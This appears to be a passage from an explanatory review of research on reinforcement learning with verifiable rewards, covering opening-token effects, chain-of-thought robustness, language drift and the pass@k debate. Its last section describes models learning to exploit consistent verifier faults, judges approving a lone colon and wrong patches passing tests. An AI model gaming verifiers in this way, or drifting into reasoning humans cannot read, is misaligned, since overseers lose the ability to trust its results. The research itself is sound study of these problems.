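The differences between the two models tend to be largest at the start of an answer. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) tested how much the first tokens matter by fixing them and letting the base model write the rest. One model they used was Olmo-3-7B, whose training data is public. When the base model's answers had to open with a full stop and two line breaks followed by "Okay", its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, rose from 42% to 78%. A version trained by reinforcement learning scored 75%. For Qwen3-14B, the opening "Alright," raised the base model's accuracy from 72% to 87%, about the same as its trained version.

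Reinforcement learning raised the probability that Olmo opens with "Okay" from 14% to 65%, and that Qwen opens with "Alright," from 4% to 58%. When the opening was already fixed, training improved accuracy only a little further.

In a late stage of Olmo's pretraining, 83% of the synthetic examples of step-by-step reasoning begin with "Okay", so the word signals that careful reasoning usually follows. To test whether the data explained the word's effect, Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout the data for this stage and trained the model again. With the original data, answers forced to begin with "Chicken" were correct 2.4% of the time, and on one factorisation problem the model produced a question about chicken nuggets instead. With the edited data, answers beginning with "Chicken" were correct 37.2% of the time, close to the same model's 38.3% with "Okay". Both figures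 are low because the retraining used a tenth of the usual data. The edited model still used "chicken" for the bird in other contexts.

The "Okay" opening also lengthened answers from an average of 4,800 tokens to 6,700, but length alone doesn't explain the gain, because some other openings produced answers about twice that long and scored below the base model with no fixed opening. In a test of the cue's position, inserting "Okay" in the first or second paragraph raised accuracy from 38% to between 69% and 71%, but inserting it in any of the next four lowered accuracy to between 23% and 30%.

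### Borrowing 4% of the tokens

The opening explains less on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, with GRPO. They tested it on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 attempts at each problem and a limit of 8,192 tokens per attempt. Training raised pass@1 from 10.00% to 19.32%. The trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, and the base model 0.3 times. In 16 answers to the same problem, the base model produced 15.6 different openings on average, and the trained model 3.2.

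To find out which differences mattered, the team changed how the base model generated answers, without training it, and measured how much of the 9.32-point gain each change recovered.

They first tried power sampling, which tests the idea that RLVR only makes a model's likely answers more likely. This method samples whole answers in proportion to their original probability raised to a power, here the fourth, so an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. Since no one can list every possible answer, the software repeatedly rewrites part of an answer and keeps or rejects the new version according to these probabilities. A low temperature also favours likely text, but it works one token at a time, without accounting for how the rest of the answer will turn out.

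Karan and Du, who proposed power sampling for reasoning, reported results close to GRPO's on MATH-500. When Zhang and colleagues tested the method on MATH-500, it raised accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%, while training raised accuracy to 84.4%. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME, power sampling scored 9.6% and 13.8%. Taking the base model's most likely token at every step scored 16.7% and 13.3%, and the trained model scored about 23% in both years. Power sampling also left more answers unfinished or stuck in repetition, so it might do better with a different length limit or other settings.

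The next experiment ran both models side by side on the same text. When their most likely next tokens differed, the software used the trained model's token. Otherwise it sampled from the base model. The models disagreed at about 4% of positions, or roughly 250 tokens per answer. Using the trained model's tokens at those positions raised pass@1 to 18.44%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training. The answers averaged 6,217 tokens, compared with 6,504 for the trained model and 3,248 for the base model. They were still more varied than the trained model's answers, and with 256 attempts per problem the mixture solved more problems than the trained model.

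All these mixed answers began with "Alright". Forcing only that word, with no later tokens from the trained model, gave 13.23%, or 35% of the gain. Adding the trained model's later tokens raised the result by another 5.2 points. In another test, the software used the base model's own most likely token at each disagreement instead of the trained model's token. This gave 14.74%, so most of the benefit came from the specific tokens the trained model supplied.

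| Method on the 120 AIME problems | pass@1 | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00% | 0% |
| Forced "Alright" | 13.23% | 35% |
| "Alright", then the base model's top token at disagreements | 14.74% | 51% |
| Trained model's token at disagreements | 18.44% | 90.5% |
| "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.48% | −59% |
| Trained model | 19.32% | 100% |

### Why adding "Wait" doesn't work

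Because the trained model wrote "Wait" so often, Zhang and colleagues tried to get the same benefit by automatically inserting the word into the base model's answers. Adding it whenever the base model began a new section straight after a formula cut accuracy by more than half. Using it whenever it was among the base model's five most likely tokens reduced accuracy to 6.25%. All 282 answers with six or more insertions were wrong, although the trained model wrote the word nearly six times per answer and did well.

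The base and trained models differ in where they write "Wait". One AIME problem asks for the number of pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y), so the solutions form two families, with 51 and 67 pairs. The base model failed in all 16 attempts. In one answer that combined tokens from both models, the text reached a total of 118. The base model would have started a new section there, but the trained model's token was "Wait". The base model then wrote most of the check, which showed that the pair (0, 0) belonged to both families and gave the correct answer of 117.

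A well-placed doubt doesn't always help. In a problem about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola, a mixed answer relied on the assumption that the diagonals ran along the coordinate axes, which they don't have to. The trained model's token was again "Wait", followed by a question about whether the assumption was necessarily true. But the rest of the answer still relied on it, and the final result was 959 instead of 480.

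Words like "Wait" also make up only a small part of what the trained model contributes. The team examined 38 correct mixed answers to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. About three quarters of the tokens taken from the trained model were ordinary changes of wording, while opening and reflective words made up 2.6%. Some of the wording changes may have no effect, but the experiment can't separate them from the ones that matter.

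The base model's uncertainty shows roughly where the important choices are. A classifier that used only the base model's probabilities and the position in the text found 90% of the positions where training had changed the probabilities most, and 54% to 62% of the positions it flagged were correct. But the classifier couldn't supply the right token, and applying power sampling only at the flagged positions brought no improvement.

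### Why the shares don't add up

Zhang and colleagues measured the later tokens only in answers that already began with "Alright", and did not test how much they would help after a different opening. The table therefore does not establish that 35% of the gain is due to the opening and most of the rest to later tokens.

The shares of the gain that individual changes recover need not add up to 100%. Suppose a model solves a problem only if it both starts carefully and checks for double counting. Either change alone would recover none of the gain, and the two together would recover all of it. If either change were enough, each would recover 100%, and their shares would add up to 200%. Real changes can fall anywhere between these cases because every token affects all the text after it. Changes can also work against each other. "Alright" helped on its own, but combining it with a forced "Wait"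 reduced accuracy to 0.26%, far below the accuracy with either rule for inserting "Wait" by itself.

A recovery share therefore measures what a change can achieve in a particular setting. It depends on the problems and the trained model used for comparison, which helps explain why the same opening recovered nearly the whole gain for Wang and colleagues but only about a third here. The two teams used different models, training problems and length limits, so it's unclear which difference matters most.

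### Recovering from an inserted error

If training strengthens checking, a reasoning model should be able to recover when its written reasoning goes wrong. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested this on nine open-weight models, some of which had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1 instead of through RLVR of their own. They took 600 mathematics problems that every model had solved, cut off each model's reasoning at one of five points, and changed the text there. The changes included a wrong step, a false fact, random characters, a paragraph from Wikipedia, and the start of reasoning on an unrelated topic. The model then generated eight continuations from each altered text.

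Most models reached the correct answer in at least five of the eight continuations on nearly every problem. Larger models recovered more reliably, and early changes did more harm than late ones. The team also inserted up to five wrong steps, with some of the model's own reasoning between them, and the two strongest models were still more than 99% accurate.

Recovery usually began with an expression of doubt. In undisturbed reasoning, about 15% of sentences questioned what came before. The share rose sharply after a change and returned to normal within about five sentences. When the team had another model paraphrase the reasoning so far, only about 7% of the paraphrased sentences expressed doubt. The reasoning model then continued in the same confident style, and its accuracy fell more consistently than after any other change, including the wrong steps. For most models, the reasoning also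 became shorter.

Models write more when they recover from a disruption to their reasoning. In eight of the nine models, inserting a wrong step made the reasoning 9% to 32% longer, and inserting a false fact made it 11% to 66% longer. A Wikipedia paragraph made it at least 53% longer, and 665% longer in the smallest model. In the ninth model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, the reasoning became about five times as long after a wrong step. It grew just as much after the team inserted a correct step, so the error did not cause most of the increase.

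These results probably overstate how well models catch their own mistakes. The team used only problems that every model could already solve, and a different model wrote the wrong steps. One model responded with "Wait" even to a correct inserted step, which suggests that unfamiliar text is enough to trigger a check. A model's own mistakes look like the rest of its text, so they may be harder to notice. In a separate test of finding the first mistake in someone else's reasoning, OpenAI's o3 found 92% of the mistakes in tracking shuffled objects but only 64% of those in sorting words.

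von Recum and colleagues also tried adding "Wait" straight after each change, this time on logic problems. When the inserted text was about an unrelated topic, this raised the recovery rate by 7 to 21 percentage points, depending on where the change occurred. After a wrong step it gained less than one point, perhaps because the models already recovered from almost all of those.

### When the reasoning drifts away from ordinary language

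Outcome rewards give a model no direct incentive to keep its reasoning readable. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer, and evaluators of later models have found passages that make no sense to a human reader. Sullivan and Koller (2026) study this problem, which they call language drift, mathematically and experimentally in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*.

They write $x$ for a question, $z$ for the written reasoning and $y$ for an answer. A model $\pi$ that answers questions with outcome rewards earns, on average,

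$$R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sum_z \pi(z\mid x)\,\pi(y\mid x,z)\Big]$$

where $y$ is the correct answer. The sum runs over every possible piece of reasoning, so it doesn't matter which one leads to the answer. A model that is right 80% of the time in plain English earns the same reward as one that is right 80% of the time in a private shorthand. Drift is the average divergence between human language, $P$, and the model:

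$$\text{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sum_{z,y}P(z,y\mid x)\log\frac{P(z,y\mid x)}{\pi(z,y\mid x)}\Big]$$

Sullivan and Koller prove that under RLVR this quantity can grow without limit while the reward stays the same or rises. Under supervised fine-tuning it has a finite limit, because the training compares the model's reasoning with the examples word by word and penalizes large departures from them. The proof shows only that drift is possible under RLVR, and it doesn't account for the drift penalty that some versions of GRPO use. In practice, a fine-tuned model can drift more than one trained with RLVR.

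Their experiments suggest that drift occurs when a model has to learn something new. They trained small base models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on grade-school word problems, using either RLVR or supervised fine-tuning, with five runs for each combination. Qwen could already solve many of the problems. Its main fault was making up further questions after giving an answer, which hurt its score because the program marked only the last answer. About two thirds of its improvement under RLVR came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma could solve very few problems at the start and had to learn more.

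To measure readability, the researchers showed part of each solution, without the question, to three other small models and asked them to guess the solution's final answer. For Llama and Gemma, the reasoning was harder to follow after RLVR than after fine-tuning, even between versions with similar accuracy. For Qwen, there was almost no difference. Separate RLVR runs of Llama or Gemma were also less readable to each other than separate fine-tuned runs, so each run seems to have changed the written reasoning in a different way. In one example, a Llama model confused the price of a dog with the price of grooming it.

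This is weak evidence for a general rule. It comes from three models with at most 1.5 billion parameters and one set of problems, and Qwen differs from the other two in more than its starting ability. The fine-tuned models had also learned from clearly written solutions, which gave them an advantage in readability.

Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach, and they infer that developers can't keep reasoning readable without losing some performance. However, their definition of drift counts changes in the answers as well as in the reasoning. Suppose people get a question right 90% of the time. A model that writes just like them but is right 99.9% of the time has a drift of about 0.37, and at 99.9999% the drift rises to about 1.06, though the reasoning is just as readable. The theorem therefore doesn't show that keeping reasoning readable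 requires giving up much accuracy.

The paper does not test this theorem by experiment, but DeepSeek's trial gives some idea of how much performance might be lost. DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language while training a 7-billion-parameter model. Without this reward, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. With it, the language stayed consistent, accuracy in mathematics was about the same, and results in coding were slightly worse.

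## Whether training adds ability or makes existing ability reliable

RLVR makes a model more reliable at problems it could already solve some of the time. Researchers disagree about whether it also lets the model solve problems it could not solve before. In most published comparisons on mathematics, the base model solves about as many problems as the trained model, or more, when both get a few hundred attempts at each problem. The exceptions mostly involve longer training, solutions from a stronger model, or tools such as search.

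### How pass@k curves cross

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, the model solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B. The average scores are then:

| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model's pass@k | Trained model's pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 0.997 | 0.50 |

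With one attempt, the trained model is four times as good, so it is the better choice for someone who wants a single answer. The base model does better from 9 attempts on, and with 256 it almost certainly solves both problems.

The curves can cross only if training lowered the model's success rate on some problem. If the rate on B had stayed at 2%, the trained model would have been ahead at every k.

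### The evidence that training only sharpens

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for this crossing in real models by comparing trained models with their base models. They mainly used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. The tests covered mathematics, programming and problems with images. They allowed 128 attempts per problem on most mathematics tests and 1,024 on small competition sets.

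The trained models did better with few attempts per problem, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics test as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. On the 2024 AIME, even trained models that started nearly 30 points ahead fell behind. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once, including all 19 that its trained version solved.

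Yue and colleagues concluded that a trained model's reasoning comes from its base model and stays within the base model's limits. As further evidence, they showed that the base model gave high probability to the trained model's answers, though they tested this on only two problems.

Over 450 steps of GRPO, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 9.9% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell from 67.2% to 64.3%. On MATH-500, pass@256 first rose from 96.2% to 97.2% and then fell to 95.4%, so whether training appears to raise or lower pass@256 can depend on when it stops. The choice of algorithm made little difference to pass@256 on new problems, where six algorithms scored between 67.0% and 69.7%, compared with 69.1% for the base model.

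### Which problems gain

In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025), Kim, Shrestha and colleagues sorted problems by how often the base model solved them in 256 attempts. They used two Qwen models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. In the smaller model, training raised the success rate by 36.6 percentage points on training problems the base model had solved 65 to 128 times, but by only 0.6 points on those it had solved one to four times.

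Their explanation is that very hard problems usually give no training signal, so easier problems determine the update. That update can make correct answers to the hard problems even rarer.

Kim and colleagues describe this as improving results on the easier problems while worsening them on the hardest. Their figures are clearer evidence that training did little for the hardest problems than that it made the model worse at them. Of 18 test problems that the base model had solved one to four times, three fell to zero solves after training, but four moved up to a higher bracket. The smaller model's pass@256 on the test fell from 97.2% to 97.0%, a difference of one problem in 500.

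Another experiment suggests that training does more than repeat what the base model already did. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on its own correct answers, its test accuracy rose from 62.6% to 63.4%. Fine-tuning it on the trained model's correct answers raised accuracy to 74.2%, almost matching the trained model's 74.8%. The trained model's answers were evidently better examples to learn from, though they were not longer than the base model's and used words such as "wait" less often. The base model might still have occasionally produced answers of this quality.

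### Loss of variety

After training, a model's attempts at a question resemble each other more, which makes extra attempts less useful. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) measured how varied 32 final answers to the same question were. For a model called ProRL, training reduced the variety from the equivalent of roughly 3.7 equally common answers to roughly 1.9, while average accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.4%. The model's choice of individual tokens became slightly less predictable during training, so more varied wording doesn't guarantee more varied answers.

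The loss of variety can be extreme in formal mathematics. According to *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers* (2026), one prover trained with reinforcement learning gives nearly identical proofs each time it gets the same prompt. Varying the prompt helped this prover in all three repetitions of the experiment, but hurt a prover that had learned from examples. Some of the lost variety may therefore be recoverable.

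Raising the temperature is only a partial remedy. When Yue and colleagues raised it until the trained model's output was as varied as the base model's, the trained model improved slightly at large k but still fell short of the base model.

A model can become more reliable without losing this much variety. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment with borrowed tokens, the mixture of the two models that nearly matched the trained model's pass@1 had a higher pass@256, at 67.5% against 61.4%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that training should concentrate the model's answers on easy problems, such as A in the example above, and preserve variety on problems it can barely solve, such as B.

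### Counting only valid reasoning

Pass@k counts a correct answer as a success even if the model reached it by faulty reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that this overstates the ability of base models. They propose CoT-Pass@K, which uses the same formula but counts an attempt only if both its answer and its written reasoning are correct. If a model reaches the right answer in ten of 1,024 attempts, always by faulty reasoning, its pass@1024 is 1 and its CoT-Pass@1024 is 0.

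Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by DAPO. They used an 8-billion-parameter model to judge each piece of reasoning several times, and checked some of its hardest decisions by hand. The base model caught up with the trained model under ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found. But the trained model stayed clearly ahead under CoT-Pass@K on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, up to 1,024 attempts. The two models differed little on MATH-500 and another competition set, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

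They also give a theoretical reason to expect better reasoning. Let $p$ be the share of attempts with valid reasoning, $\alpha$ the chance that valid reasoning ends in the right answer, and $\beta$ the same chance for flawed reasoning. In a large group, the average advantages under GRPO are

$$\bar{A}_{\text{valid}} = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \bar{A}_{\text{flawed}} = -\frac{p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

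where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With $p$ = 0.3, $\alpha$ = 0.9 and $\beta$ = 0.2, valid reasoning gets about +1.00 and flawed reasoning −0.43. Training therefore favours valid reasoning whenever it succeeds more often, even though the verifier sees only the answer. This doesn't settle the dispute, because making the base model's own valid reasoning more common would satisfy the theorem equally well.

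The experiment is stronger evidence, but it depends on the judge's accuracy. If the base model reaches the right answer to a problem by luck 100 times, and the judge has a 1% chance of wrongly approving each solution, there is a 63% chance that it approves at least one. Such mistakes would raise the base model's score and hide part of the gap. A judge that rejected untidy but valid solutions would exaggerate the gap.

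Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read the reasoning for some of the hardest problems themselves. In grade-school mathematics, they found valid reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems that the base model solved and 23 of the 25 that the trained model solved. For the AIME, the counts were five of six for the base model and four of six for the trained model. These samples are too small to rule out the difference that Wen and colleagues report for a larger model.

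### Longer training

Another reply is that most experiments stop training too early. Researchers at Nvidia developed ProRL, a method for prolonged training that periodically resets the reference model in the drift penalty and uses other techniques to keep attempts varied. They reported that it produced new reasoning patterns and expanded the range of problems a 1.5-billion-parameter model could solve.

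Wu and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on ProRL, then checked this question by question. They gave the models between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per question, depending on the test. For the second version of ProRL, the counts were:

| Solved at least once by | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both models | 2,388 |
| Only the trained model | 48 |
| Only the base model | 175 |
| Neither | 793 |

The losses outnumber the gains by more than three to one. Of the 48 gains, 39 came from subjects other than mathematics, including logic puzzles and programming. In three kinds of puzzle, the first version of ProRL scored higher than its base model at every number of attempts tested. This supports the ProRL team's suggestion that earlier studies found no expansion partly because they trained on a single subject.

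In other tasks, training improved only reliability. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL answered 96% of questions correctly at the first attempt, while its base model answered 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. Larger models changed less. Out of about 2,900 questions, a model with 14 billion parameters became able to solve 8 that it couldn't solve before training, and lost the ability to solve 23.

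In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied a 1.5-billion-parameter model during training using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. Short training mainly strengthened features linked to layout, such as breaks between steps and the markers around an answer. When the researchers artificially strengthened these features in the base model, the share of correct answers in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% for the trained model. Accuracy regardless of format changed much less.

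Continuing the training for 2,000 steps raised accuracy, scored regardless of format, from 30.0% to 40.8%, so longer training improved more than the formatting of answers. But this is pass@1 accuracy, so the gain might reflect greater reliability on problems the model could already sometimes solve.

With a second small model, the team examined 29 grade-school problems that the base model got wrong and the trained model got right. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. The team had selected the problems on the basis of one failed attempt, and the base model's average success rate on them was 23.5%, so its success with more attempts is not very surprising. A newly correct answer therefore need not mean a new ability, but the result provides little evidence about problems that the base model almost never solves.

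### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation trains a model to imitate a stronger model's solutions. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model at every k. They concluded that distillation, unlike RLVR, can introduce new reasoning patterns.

Kim and colleagues studied what a student model learns from its teacher. One of their models had been trained on 800,000 DeepSeek-R1 responses. They trained another on a different teacher's solutions, using only problems that the student could already solve sometimes. They reasoned that this second model would pick up the teacher's way of working but no new knowledge. The second model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 60% to 68%, but the base model caught up when both were given many attempts. On the 2025 AIME, the model trained on DeepSeek-R1 responses solved 70.0% of the problems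 within 256 attempts, while the base model solved 56.7% even with 512.

This suggests that new knowledge expands what a model can do, while a better method mostly makes it more reliable. However, the two students also had different teachers and very different amounts of training, so the experiment doesn't isolate knowledge as the cause.

Wu and colleagues made a closer comparison by training the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same dataset with either supervised fine-tuning or DAPO. On Minerva, DAPO scored higher with one attempt (40.8% versus 36.0%), but supervised fine-tuning scored higher with 256 attempts (66.9% versus 55.2%).

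Curriculum reinforcement learning combines reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) first gave a model 256 attempts at each training problem to find the limit of its ability. They then fine-tuned it on a stronger model's solutions to 20 problems near that limit, and trained it with GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. After three such rounds, average pass@256 across five models was 9.8 points higher than for the base models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points.

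The average for ordinary RLVR combines very different results. The method raised pass@256 by about 14 points for Qwen3-8B and lowered it by about 15 for a Llama model. For Qwen3-8B, ordinary RLVR beat the curriculum on two of the three tests. Some of the base scores also look too low. Cai and colleagues report a pass@1 of 17.7% on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-7B, while Yue and colleagues measured 34.5%. If the test conditions lowered the base models' scores, part of the gain could come from learning to cope with those conditions. The study also has no run that used the teacher's solutions without reinforcement learning, so it can't show how much each contributed.

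### Models that can search

Many tasks let a model act, see what happens, and act again. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) extends pass@k to these tasks with pass@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each can use up to T rounds of interaction. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, a model may have to search for the director's name first and then use it in a second search. Extra attempts with only one search each wouldn't help a model that didn't know the name.

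Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 200 questions with a search tool, then tested it on 100 new questions that needed two dependent searches. With one attempt per question, the base model did slightly better, at 36.3% to the trained model's 33.5%. The trained model overtook it at about four attempts, and with 64 attempts it solved 81 questions to the base model's 77. This is the opposite of the usual pattern in mathematics. Fine-tuning on expert searches for the same 200 training questions reduced the number solved with 64 attempts to 73.

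The model trained by reinforcement learning solved five questions that the base model missed, and missed one that the base model solved. If each of these six changes were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would happen about 22% of the time. Six results also changed on a control test in mathematics, which the training had not covered, with three questions gained and three lost. The contrast with fine-tuning is clearer, because the model trained by reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the fine-tuned model missed, and missed only one that the fine-tuned model solved.

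Zhai and colleagues call the gain an expansion of ability, but they explain it as a reweighting of strategies the base model already had. The trained model made better use of search results without needing more rounds of search than the base model.

### When reliable steps add up to a new ability

When a task has many steps, it is hard to tell whether training has added ability or made existing ability more reliable. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR makes a model better at basic steps, and that this lets it solve complex problems the base model could not.

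Suppose a base model gets each step of a task right half the time, and training raises this to 90%. On a task of 10 independent steps, the chance of success rises from about 0.1% to 35%. Given 256 attempts, the base model would have a 22% chance of solving the task at least once. On a task of 20 steps, the base model would succeed about once in a million attempts, and the trained model 12% of the time. The same training then looks like better reliability on the shorter task and a new ability on the longer one.

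Much of the disagreement may therefore come from the choice of test. A base model has a fair chance of getting every step right at least once in a few hundred attempts at a competition problem with a short solution, but not at a problem that requires a long chain of steps.

### What pass@k can and cannot show

At large k, pass@k can reveal that a model is able to solve a problem it usually gets wrong, but it is much less reliable for showing that a model can't solve a problem. Kim and colleagues calculate that 256 failures in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of up to 1.2%. A model can solve a problem with such a low success rate in one run and fail to solve it in the next, without any change in the model.

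Lucky guesses become a serious problem at large k. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniformly random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time, and within 8,192 attempts almost always. Wu and colleagues report that ProRL's base model solved 93.3% of the 2024 AIME problems within 8,192 attempts, while ProRL solved 83.3%. Models don't guess uniformly, but a model whose answers vary more is more likely to hit the right one by luck, so some of this difference may not reflect reasoning. Programming tests are less vulnerable to this, because a wrong program will rarely pass every unit test by luck. On one such test, AceReason-Nemotron's developers reported that their model stayed ahead of its base model up to 1,024 attempts.

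A base model may also have seen the test problems in pretraining and need only a few attempts to recall a solution. Wen and colleagues note that without the pretraining data, no one can distinguish this from solving an easy problem. They therefore give more weight to the 2025 AIME, which appeared after their base model's training data ended. The gap in valid reasoning was especially large on that exam.

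Scores on small tests are noisy even at pass@1. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) repeated evaluations of nine models 20 times, changing only the random seed that controls sampling. Scores on the 2024 AIME varied by up to 15 percentage points. The test has 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds more than 3 points, and a small gain in a single run is weak evidence of real improvement.

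Scores from repeated training runs can vary less on a larger test. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), scores from three training runs of a 32-billion-parameter coding model had a standard deviation of at most about half a point, compared with 0.7 to 1 point for a 7-billion-parameter model. Reproducing someone else's result can be harder. When Wen and colleagues followed the published DAPO recipe, they reached about 44% on the AIME, not the reported 50% or more, and another team had already obtained a similar result. Training still produced a large gain.

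### How far this applies to frontier models

None of these experiments tested a frontier model. The largest models had 32 billion parameters, and many had fewer than 8 billion. The comparison requires a copy of the model from before RLVR, which developers of the strongest closed models don't release.

The training runs were small too. The 450-step run by Yue and colleagues used about 460,000 attempts, whereas Reflection AI used more than 100 million for its 2026 model. A longer run on varied tasks gives a model more chances to turn rare successes into common ones and then build on them. ProRL's results suggest that this happens in some tasks, but also that losses can continue. Yue and colleagues left open whether models trained in much larger runs would overtake the base model, and suggested that repeated interaction with an environment might help.

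The mathematical discoveries of 2026 show that frontier systems can find proofs that no person had written. They don't show how much of this ability came from RLVR, because these systems also benefit from better pretraining and many attempts at the same problem. The small-model results are good evidence that short training on mathematics mostly improves reliability, but poor evidence for a general limit on reinforcement learning.

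### What each view predicts about residual errors

If RLVR mainly makes existing ability more reliable, a model that fails a task should usually solve it in at least one of its other attempts. Kim and colleagues' results for their smaller trained model fit this. On MATH-500, it was right in 74.2% of single attempts, and at least one of 256 attempts was right for 97.0% of the problems. Its most common answer was right for only 80.8%, so for about one problem in six, the model found the right answer but gave a particular wrong answer more often. Taking a vote among attempts would not correct those errors, but reliably checking each answer would.

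On this view, more training of the same kind could remove many errors on problems like A but would make performance on problems like B worse. A model that no longer solved problems like B even occasionally would need new examples or a training method that preserves variety.

On the more optimistic view, training on longer and more varied tasks should reduce errors, including those the base model would make however many times it tried. The remaining failures should then be mostly in kinds of work that the training left out, or where the model succeeded too rarely to learn. If Wen and colleagues are right about valid reasoning, training should also reduce faulty steps that happen to lead to correct answers, even though the reward does not penalise them directly.

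By definition, most residual errors occur on tasks that the trained model usually solves, so under both views it has the ability to solve them. The views differ more about a model that fails a task the same way every time. The model may never have had the ability, or training may have removed an approach that once worked in a few attempts out of a hundred. Only a comparison with the base model can distinguish these cases.

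## What a check of the final answer misses

RLVR makes a mistake less frequent only if the mistake lowers the reward. Some mistakes don't, because the verifier accepts a wrong answer or because the answer is correct despite a faulty step. A model can also reach the correct answer without relying on its written reasoning, in which case rewarding the answer does little to improve that reasoning.

### How often verifiers are wrong

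A verifier may reject a correct answer, such as "0.5" when the stored answer is "1/2", or accept a wrong one. An attempt that passes the verifier but fails the intended task is called an accepted error. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier mistakes and found that whether verifiers wrongly reject or wrongly accept answers depends on what they check and who built them.

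Programs that compare mathematical answers with a stored answer mostly err by rejecting correct ones. At least 99% of the answers they accept are correct, but on average they reject 7% to 14% of correct answers. On general science questions, they reject 42% to 65% of correct answers. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct, and most of these differed from the stored answer only in language, formatting or notation.

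Unit tests accept incorrect code more often than they reject correct code, because they can't cover every input. The three Fibonacci tests described earlier would accept a function that returns 0, 1 and 55 for the inputs 0, 1 and 10 and fails on everything else. For 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, an automated search found a wrong patch that passed the tests.

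Language models used as judges also tend to be too lenient. On MATH-500, one judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Researchers have also got judges to approve a response consisting of a single colon.

Nearly all of these rates were measured on fixed sets of answers. The model's answers change during training, and the verifier's error rate can change with them.

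### Random errors

The simplest case is a verifier whose mistakes depend only on whether the attempt is correct, and not on what it looks like. Let $a$ be the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong attempt and $b$ the chance that it rejects a correct one. Correct attempts then earn $1-b$ on average and wrong attempts earn $a$, a difference of

$$J = 1 - a - b$$

GRPO compares attempts with each other, so learning is driven only by $J$, the average reward for correct attempts minus the average reward for wrong ones. If the verifier accepts 20% of wrong attempts and rejects 10% of correct ones, correct attempts get an average reward of 0.9 and wrong attempts get 0.2, so $J$ is 0.7. When $J$ is 0, the reward is unrelated to correctness, and when it is below 0, wrong attempts get a higher average reward than correct ones.

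In theory, a model trained with a positive $J$ learns more slowly but ends up just as good. One study that Gupta and Joshi reviewed reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which lowers $J$ to 0.2. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% under correct rewards. But a Llama model collapsed when only 30% of the questions had reversed rewards, so $J$ alone doesn't determine the outcome.

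### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

A model can't learn to exploit a random error, but it can learn to exploit a consistent one. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied this by adding deliberate faults to a correct verifier. The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B with DAPO for 500 steps, with four attempts at each question. Before training, the models solved 20.6% and 16.2% of the questions. Afterwards, their pass@1 depended on the fault:

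| Verifier | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
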